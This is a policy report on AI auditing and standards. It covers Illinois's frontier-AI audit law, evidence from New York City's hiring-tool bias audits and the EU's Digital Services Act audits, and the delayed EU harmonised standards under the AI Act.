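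Illinois does not accredit, license or register auditors, so the company makes the first judgement of whether an auditor is competent. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, but not a list of qualified auditors. The act contains no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. In the EU, a national authority must designate a notified body before that body may assess high-risk AI.

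### California and New York

Illinois's frontier AI safety law covers much the same companies as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. All three laws require developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents.

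Illinois requires an outside auditor to check every year whether developers follow their own frameworks. Neither California nor New York requires an annual outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. If a developer in California publishes a good framework and ignores it, the state may find out only from a whistleblower, an incident or an investigation.

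The Illinois audits could also help California and New York, because the same developers have similar duties in all three states and the redacted reports will be public. If an auditor found that a company had ignored its framework, officials in the other two states would have good reason to ask whether it had broken their laws too.

### Proposals in California and Congress

Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover who may audit AI, not who must be audited. The state's Assure Act, which Engadget reported on in December 2026, is still a proposal.

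By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

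All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, so Illinois could continue to require audits. Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the state's emergency management agency judges the two sufficiently similar and the federal law requires independent third-party audits that are at least as strict. Evaluations by government staff might not meet that condition, so a frontier developer with federal evaluators in its offices might still have to hire a private auditor for Illinois.

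## What have compulsory audits of algorithms achieved so far?

The Illinois audits and the AI Act's outside assessments have not started yet, so evidence about compulsory audits has to come from two older laws that have run long enough to judge. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and very large online platforms published their first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. Both laws have produced many audits, but little evidence that the audited systems became fairer or safer.

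### New York's bias audit

Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age, disability or pregnancy.

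The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss bias near the top. An employer might interview only the top 5% of applicants, and few women might reach that level even if half of them score above the median.

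US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.67 can satisfy the city by publishing it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Local Law 144 relies on publicity. Applicants can avoid employers with unfair tools, which gives employers a reason to choose fairer ones. This works only if applicants can find the audits.

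### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and reverses the weights does not. Each employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit, and outsiders cannot see the weights.

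An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might never have heard of the law, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Because of it, researchers can't tell how many employers break the law, though they can count those that visibly comply.

The same discretion could skew which audits are published. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more, so an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it. In the 13 distinct audit reports they collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This could be because most of the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or because employers with worse tools did not publish their audits.

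The city will struggle to find out which, because enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants rarely know that a tool has rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's agency had found one, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out these bias audits, reports that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

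### What New York's audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the bias audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register, and some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones online.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios. For example, an audit with one low ratio out of 20 counts towards the 53%, even though 95% of its ratios are above 0.8.

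Many of the ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.8, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected only 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it selected, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

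The law allows auditors to use test data instead of real hiring records when an employer has too few, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditors had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results could not show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring.

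The audits' results were not comparable, even though the law fixed the formula. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with scope because the European Commission names the services that need an audit, which are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This makes a missing report easy to spot. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that the shopping site Temu had not published one by December 2025. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, so the law now covers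 a general-purpose chatbot. But the law's duties concern matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Article 37 of the act requires each service to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with dozens of obligations. These include assessing and reducing the risks from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. For each obligation, the auditor either gives an opinion (positive, positive with comments, or negative) or declines to reach a conclusion.

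*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors of New York's hiring tools, audited Wikipedia. KPMG's comparison of the first two rounds suggests modest progress.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
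|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions barely changed, partly because a platform can fail overall while meeting most of its obligations. The opinions on individual obligations improved, but these percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives 90 positive opinions and 10 negative ones, then reaches no conclusion on those 10 obligations the next year, the negative share falls from 10% to zero even if the platform has not changed.

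In the first round of audits, FTI gave X negative opinions for not properly assessing or reducing the risks its service posed. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points and hired BDO for the second round. BDO declined to reach a conclusion wherever the European Commission was investigating, so at least two of the negative opinions disappeared, and X finished the round without a negative opinion on any individual obligation. On 5 December 2025, shortly after the second-round reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations.

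Wikipedia's results moved in the opposite direction, from meeting all 77 of its obligations in the first round to having the highest share of negative opinions in the second, with the same auditor. A stricter audit seems a more likely explanation than a sudden drop in Wikipedia's compliance. The counting method may also have exaggerated the change, because the auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

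### Declining to judge

In the first round, auditors left 53 obligations unjudged because the Commission was investigating them, and called another 57 inconclusive, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026). EY skipped 14 obligations at Facebook alone. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. An industry group that includes the three big firms recommends leaving such obligations unjudged, and Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

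Holznagel (2025) argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip an obligation because it is under investigation, and that a second opinion would be most useful on these obligations. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so it could not cite a lack of access as a reason for skipping them.

The auditors' worry has some basis. FTI assessed the obligations under investigation and concluded that X gave outside researchers the required access to its data, while the Commission preliminarily found that it did not. But a published disagreement at least lets readers compare the reasons on each side, which they cannot do when an auditor declines to judge. By December 2025, according to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice of skipping obligations under investigation, so auditors had little reason to stop.

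### Criteria that companies set themselves

In the first round of audits, companies often decided for themselves what counted as complying with vague parts of the law. Holznagel found that EY's audit of Facebook mostly repeated the law's wording as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where it had them. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's suspensions began at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but EY had agreed in its contract not to give "opinions of legal interpretation". A company can pass such an audit by choosing lenient definitions, much as a frontier developer in Illinois could by writing a lax framework.

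DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked whether eight platforms let influencers label their advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors seemed to disagree about what the rule required, and some tested it more rigorously than others.

More detailed official guidance may help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now measure themselves against them. They were writing on 1 December 2026, when some third-round reports had yet to appear. In one of the published reports, FTI judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected its arguments against checking every visitor's age. Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks, and only the authorities can force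 a company to end a breach that an auditor identifies.

The first-round audits were weakest on the algorithms themselves. EY's report on YouTube explicitly gives no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about other platforms. EY did check whether the code and documents for YouTube's recommender system matched YouTube's public description. That is a useful test of honesty, but it does not show whether the system steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm.

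KPMG reports that negative audit opinions on the rules for recommender systems fell to zero in the second round of audits. Those rules require platforms to explain how their recommendations work and to offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user. A platform could meet both requirements while its default recommendations remained harmful, so better audit results do not necessarily mean less harm.

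### Have the systems improved?

New York's published audits do not show what the law has achieved. Gerchick and colleagues had 25 reports from 2023 but could compare only 13 of them with a report from another year. The reports often lacked version numbers, so a higher impact ratio might have come from a fairer tool, a different group of applicants or a change in the auditor's data. The law also does not require figures on bias among human recruiters, so the audits do not show whether the tools are fairer than the people they assist. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

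There is some evidence that platforms' paperwork has improved under the European audits. Zornetta found that auditors had caught material errors in the public disclosures of nearly all the platforms. In the second round, the share of negative opinions on the main duty to publish reports about content moderation fell from 31% to 22%. The audits may well have contributed to this fall, since auditors told companies what to correct. But the share of negative opinions on another duty, to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported, rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG also found little evidence that platforms' short-term fixes in this area would last.

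The clearest changes to products came from the Commission's own enforcement. TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded users, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive personal data. KPMG traces both to the Commission's requests for information, not to audits. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before any audit report came out. Audit findings may have helped the Commission's staff, but the published record does not show it.

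Scott and Jahangir point out that the European reports do not address whether platforms keep their users safe. An auditor could measure part of this directly by opening test accounts for fictional 13-year-olds each year and counting how much harmful material the platform recommends to those accounts. Without such measurements before and after an audit, and from similar unaudited platforms, a rise in positive audit opinions could reflect safer systems, better records or more forgiving auditors.

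## What are harmonised standards, and how far has Europe got with them?

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to harmonised standards. A company that follows one gets the presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. By late October 2026 Europe had one harmonised standard for AI, on how providers manage quality. It had none for the AI systems themselves, although the first high-risk rules apply from December 2027.

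### How a standard gains legal force

Europe has regulated many products this way since the 1980s, because legislators cannot rewrite a law each time a test method improves. The European Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national organisations such as Germany's DIN.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee of experts, JTC 21. The committee writes a draft, and the national members collect comments on it and vote. The committee then revises the text, and the members usually vote again. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft that became EN 18286, the quality-management standard. Its public consultation ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Lumenova AI (2025). CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the final vote closed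 on 11 June. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) had announced the standard's publication by 24 July.

Companies could follow EN 18286 from then on, but doing so did not yet give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption starts only with that citation. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026. Some accounts therefore say that the standard came out in July and others in October.

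Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The maker of a hiring tool can use its own methods, but it then has to persuade the authorities that those methods are good enough. If it follows the standard, the tool is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that suspects a problem has to show what is wrong. The presumption does not protect the company if the tool turns out to break the law.

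The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. In its amended request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the act, which concern the system's risks, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Lawyers may argue about how far the presumption applies to Article 17, but a company that follows EN 18286 perfectly gets no presumption that its product is accurate or its data are sound.

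This matters most for biometric systems, whose providers can avoid assessment by a notified body only by following standards that cover the requirements for the system. EN 18286 does not cover those requirements, so a company that sells face-recognition software would still need the assessment. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, would not help either, because the EU has not cited that standard for the AI Act.

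### From the law to a test

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and the provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. An auditor can easily check whether the instructions include a figure, but the article does not define a correct result or set an acceptable error rate. For example, if a program that marks school exams gives exactly the right grade on 80% of scripts and comes within one grade on 97%, the company selling it could state either figure.

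A standard can settle such questions. Europe has no finished standard on accuracy yet, so the following clause is invented:

> The provider shall test the system on at least 2,000 scripts that it did not use in development and that come from the kinds of school where the system will operate. Two experienced examiners shall agree the correct grade for each script. The provider shall show, with 95% confidence, that the system grades fewer than 5% of scripts wrongly.

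An auditor could check every part of this by confirming that the scripts were new to the system, comparing the schools with the intended customers, having other examiners re-mark a sample, and repeating the calculation. If the system gets 60 of 2,000 scripts wrong, its measured error rate is 3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.8%, so the system passes. If the company had tested only 200 scripts and found 6 errors, the measured rate would also be 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 5%, so the system would fail.

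People disagree about whether a standards committee should choose the 5% limit. If the standard leaves the number to the provider, the auditor can check only whether the provider met its own target. This weakness appeared in the first audits under the Digital Services Act, when auditors accepted Facebook's own definitions of vague legal terms.

Human oversight is harder to turn into a test. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits and override it, but an auditor cannot tell from the presence of a stop button whether they will notice when to press it. A useful clause might require the provider to plant 50 wrong grades among 1,000 scripts and count how many the teachers correct. The auditor could repeat the test with other teachers, since those who took part in the first would know to look for mistakes.

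### Missed deadlines

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed it again. No draft reached public consultation until the end of October, when EN 18286 did.

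That month CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, which collects material on AI policy, the measures allowed a draft to skip the final vote and go straight to publication if it passed the consultation vote. EN 18286 went through a final vote anyway.

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards were late. Parliament approved the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

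Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists where each of the main drafts stood on 10 July.

| Subject | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In public consultation until 30 July |
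| Trust framework, part 1: logging | prEN 18229-1 | In public consultation until 20 August |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | In public consultation until 16 July |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation finished; committee working through comments before a new vote |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

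In October, the European Parliament's timeline still described every standard except EN 18286 as under development. The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, which according to Longterm Wiki include human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. The Danish list has no separate entry for any of these four, though later parts of the trust framework may cover some of them.

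The Commission cited EN 18286 almost nine months after the consultation on it ended, which gives a rough idea of when it might cite the others. At that pace, it would cite the standards on risk management and cybersecurity in late April 2027 and the one on logging in May. If the consultations on bias and data quality began in September 2026 and lasted twelve weeks, as the one on EN 18286 did, those standards would follow in August or September 2027. Providers would then have about three months to adapt before the high-risk rules apply.

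This estimate could easily be too optimistic. Quality management was probably one of the easier subjects, because companies already use similar standards in other fields. Committees may find it much harder to agree on how to measure bias. Skipping the final vote would save some time, unless the consultation reveals serious disagreement.

### Why the standards are late

The original schedule was unrealistic. The Commission gave the committees less than two years, although it says a European standard takes six years to develop on average. EN 18286 took three years and five months from request to citation, which is fast by comparison.

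The committees also had to start work before the law was final. The Commission made its request in May 2023, before Parliament and the Council had agreed on the AI Act, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The Commission updated its request only in June 2025, with a new deadline two months away. No committee could realistically have written a standard, consulted on it and voted in that time.

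Seeking agreement across Europe takes time even when the experts work quickly. EN 18286 spent twelve weeks in consultation, and the final vote closed twenty weeks after that. Companies, consumer groups and public authorities can use this time to find mistakes and object to weak requirements. The Commission's review then took up to three more months.

AI is also hard for this system to standardise. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) notes that European standardisation has adapted only to a limited extent to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German body that works on standards for safety at work, similarly points to shorter innovation cycles and pressure to finish harmonised standards quickly. Experts may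 still disagree about what to measure in a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question, whereas a committee writing a test for lift brakes can draw on decades of experience.

These causes suggest different remedies. More staff could help a committee work through comments faster, but would not fix a deadline set before the law was adopted. Legislators could avoid a repeat by starting companies' compliance period only when the necessary standards exist, though companies would then have a reason to delay the standards. A fixed final date, like the one in the Digital Omnibus, limits that incentive.

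### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. The Commission must also find that no suitable standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal or is likely to be within a reasonable time. Following the common specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard would. A company that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they put more pressure on companies than voluntary standards do.

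The missed deadlines of 2025 met the first condition for the AI standards. Whether the second is met depends on what counts as a reasonable time. So far, the EU has responded to the delays mainly by extending deadlines and postponing the rules.

Common specifications could be quicker because the Commission would not need every committee to agree. But it would still need technical experts, and it could make the same mistakes in less time. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recommends using them only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and for the participation of those affected. It also warns that fragmentation could result if the EU expands their use before reforming the wider system.

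The Commission nevertheless plans to extend this fallback by allowing common specifications under other EU product rules when standards are unavailable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Questions and answers on the Single Market Strategy*.

The Commission may do best to prepare a common specification for AI accuracy or bias now and adopt it only if the corresponding standard is clearly going to miss December 2027. Some of the work might be wasted, but without it the rules could be postponed again, or take effect before companies and auditors know how to apply them.

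### General-purpose models have no standards on the way

The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission instead points developers to the voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a comparable practical tool, although the code does not provide the presumption of conformity.

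An auditor can still check some of the code's commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which concerns who manages systemic risk inside a company. Developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report uses legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to turn the duty to assign responsibilities into a detailed checklist.

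An auditor could use such a checklist to ask who has each responsibility and whether the same manager both owns a risk and provides assurance about it. They could also compare the computing power a safety team requested with what it received. The commitment to promote a "healthy risk culture" is harder to verify, since a company can hold training sessions and still ignore warnings.

A checklist like this is quicker to produce than a harmonised standard and easier to revise, which may be an advantage for now because frontier models change so fast. But a developer, an auditor and a regulator could each interpret the code differently, and there would be no cited standard to settle which of them was right.

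### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. The Commission estimates that it would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). It would also set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications. Other standards organisations could help where the need is urgent or highly specialised, and companies could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system.

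The most useful change for AI might be "interim deliverables", which would support conformity while committees finish the full standard. For example, a committee that had agreed on how to test accuracy but not on how to set the limits could release the test method first, so that auditors would at least measure the same thing. But companies might build their systems around an interim text and have to rebuild them if the final standard differs.

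The Commission also wants smaller companies, civil society, academics and public authorities to have a stronger role. In December, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of small businesses. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) asks for more openness in the work on AI standards already under way. Broader participation could improve standards, but it could also slow their development, which partly conflicts with the proposal's main aim.

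An EU proposal would make standards written under EU law free to read through dedicated repositories. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) currently lists the German edition of EN 18286 for sale from €149.80. This is a small sum for most AI providers, but it could deter a rejected job applicant or a small charity that wants to know what the provider should have done. The Commission would also set up an expert centre to give the standards system strategic direction, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

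Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late for most of the current AI standards. Even with a four-year average, standards requested in May 2023 would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The EU would also need to set realistic dates when it passes a law.

### What auditors can do in the meantime

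Auditors can already use EN 18286 to examine how a provider works. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, control of a system's life cycle, and documentation. An auditor could pick ten recent software updates and check whether the provider followed its own change procedure for each one. If the provider skipped the required tests for three of them, the auditor would have a clear finding.

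Some legal duties need little interpretation. An auditor can check whether the instructions state an accuracy level, whether the system records events automatically and whether a person can stop it. Where the law is vaguer, an auditor can still measure the system's error rates and compare them with the provider's claims. The auditor can also take test methods from draft standards, but following a draft gives no presumption of conformity, and the work may have to be repeated if the final text differs.

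Without a standard, auditors have no agreed basis for deciding whether a test result is good enough. One auditor might accept face-recognition software that misses 2% of matches, while another allows only 1%. Notified bodies that assess biometric systems will have to make such judgements from December 2027 if the standards are still missing. The AI Act provides for a group to coordinate notified bodies, and this group could reduce the differences between them by agreeing on temporary test methods and limits.

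Until then, auditors should publish the criteria they used, who chose them and the results they measured. A school learns much more from "The program gave the wrong grade on 3% of 2,000 scripts, against the company's own limit of 5%" than from "compliant with Article 15". A school that considers 3% too high can choose another product.

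## Can standards capture what matters about AI, and who should write them?

Even if Europe finishes its AI standards before December 2027, an auditor who follows them could still pass a harmful system. A test may not measure what its name suggests, and a company can follow every required procedure and still sell a bad product. Standards also contain political choices, such as how many innocent people a face-recognition system may flag, and the experts who make these choices work mostly in private. Committees of experts are well placed to decide how to test a system and what records to keep, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how much harm is acceptable.

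### Does a test measure what it names?

The European Commission will judge the finished AI standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, the bodies writing them. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission says that tests should be reproducible and appropriate, so that they can show compliance objectively.

It is easier to make a test reproducible than to make it measure what matters. If two laboratories ask a model the same 500 multiple-choice questions about viruses, they will get nearly the same score, but neither will learn whether the model could guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. A high score overstates the danger if the hard part is handling the materials, and a low score understates it if the model can look up facts as it works.

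Tests of robustness have a similar problem. The maker of face-recognition software might blur and darken its test pictures and find that accuracy barely falls. But a camera in a railway station also records crowds, odd angles and people looking at their phones. A buyer who sees the word "robust" will assume the software works in those conditions too, although the test covered only blurred and dark pictures.

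Other industries also rely on imperfect tests, and they improve them by comparing the results with what happens later. An AI standard could require the same comparison. If a test predicts that a hiring tool will misjudge 3% of applicants and the true figure after six months is 9%, the committee knows the test needs improving. Tests of dangerous abilities have to be closer to real life from the start, because nobody can wait for a real attack to check them. For example, researchers could have beginners attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, some with the model's help and some without.

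### Two measures of fairness, two verdicts

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a large company, and a hiring tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
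| All applicants selected | 450 (45%) | 310 (31%) |

An auditor who compares equally qualified men and women will find the tool fair, but its impact ratio, as New York City calculates it, is 0.31 / 0.45 = 0.69, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Suppose a share *q* of a group is qualified, and the tool selects a share *t* of the group's qualified applicants and a share *f* of its unqualified ones. The group's selection rate is then *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both sexes, their selection rates differ by the difference in *q* multiplied by (*t* − *f*), which here is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. That gap closes only if the same share of each sex is qualified, or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

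The more appropriate measure depends partly on why fewer women count as qualified. If the company defines "qualified" by managers' past ratings, and the managers underrated women, the 80% in both columns hides that bias. If the job requires a licence that fewer women hold, the lower selection rate may have a cause outside the company, though people will still disagree about whether the company should address it.

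The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that the standard will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair under the AI Act. The committee could reasonably require companies to report both measures and explain any gap between them, which would at least make audits comparable. If it chose one measure as the test of fairness, it would decide what employers owe to groups that start at a disadvantage.

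### Good procedures, bad products

Public bodies can identify discrimination without a technical standard if they look at results. Napolitano reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had found a large difference in how often men and women saw the advertisements. An auditor who checked only whether Facebook had documented its procedures could easily have missed that difference.

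The Commission recognises this danger. In its checklist, it asks for requirements on a product's design and properties, and rules out requirements on a company's competence or resources. Yet EN 18286, the only AI standard the EU has cited so far, is about a company's procedures. The committee had little choice, because the AI Act requires a quality management system.

Auditors have to examine a company's procedures for designing its system and dealing with warnings, as well as test the system itself. A test covers only the faults somebody thought of, and rare faults can take more trials to find than an auditor has time to run. Procedures also stay relevant when the product changes.

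Vague procedural requirements let the forensic laboratories that Jin and colleagues studied comply by "considering" matters they had barely tested. A better clause in an AI standard would make the company produce evidence that might count against it. For example, it could require the maker of a hiring tool to test it with 200 disabled applicants, publish the error rate and name the manager who approved the release, rather than just "consider" such applicants.

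### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to the AI Act's reliance on standards as soon as the Commission proposed the law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in private standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights.

Suppose police use face recognition cameras to scan 100,000 passers-by a day. At one setting, the software wrongly flags 100 of them, or 0.1%. A stricter setting reduces this to 10 but misses one more suspect a day. Engineers can measure this trade-off accurately, but they cannot determine from their technical expertise whether the police should stop 90 more innocent people a day to catch one more suspect.

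Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. These two items are hard to reconcile, because a committee that sets a limit on errors is interpreting the word "appropriate" in the AI Act, while omitting the limit leaves the choice to the company.

Defenders of the system can reply that the Commission oversees the committees' work and can refuse to cite a standard. According to the Commission, seven of its officials follow the AI committee's work as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. Even after a standard is cited, a national government or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Committees have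 also made value judgements for decades, for example when deciding how much risk to a child a toy standard should tolerate.

These controls work better against a standard that breaks the law than against one that makes a questionable choice within it. The Commission accepts that it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. So if error limits of 2% and 5% could both be "appropriate", the committee's preference stands. It would be better for the committee to write the test and explain what each limit would mean, and for the Commission to choose the limit in public and give its reasons. Companies would lobby the Commission instead, but the public would know whom to hold responsible.

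### Can a standard keep up?

Standards take years to write, but AI models change within months. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders describing how the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities in 2026 alone. A committee that fixed its list of tests in May 2023, when the Commission requested the AI standards, would probably have left out the most important ones.

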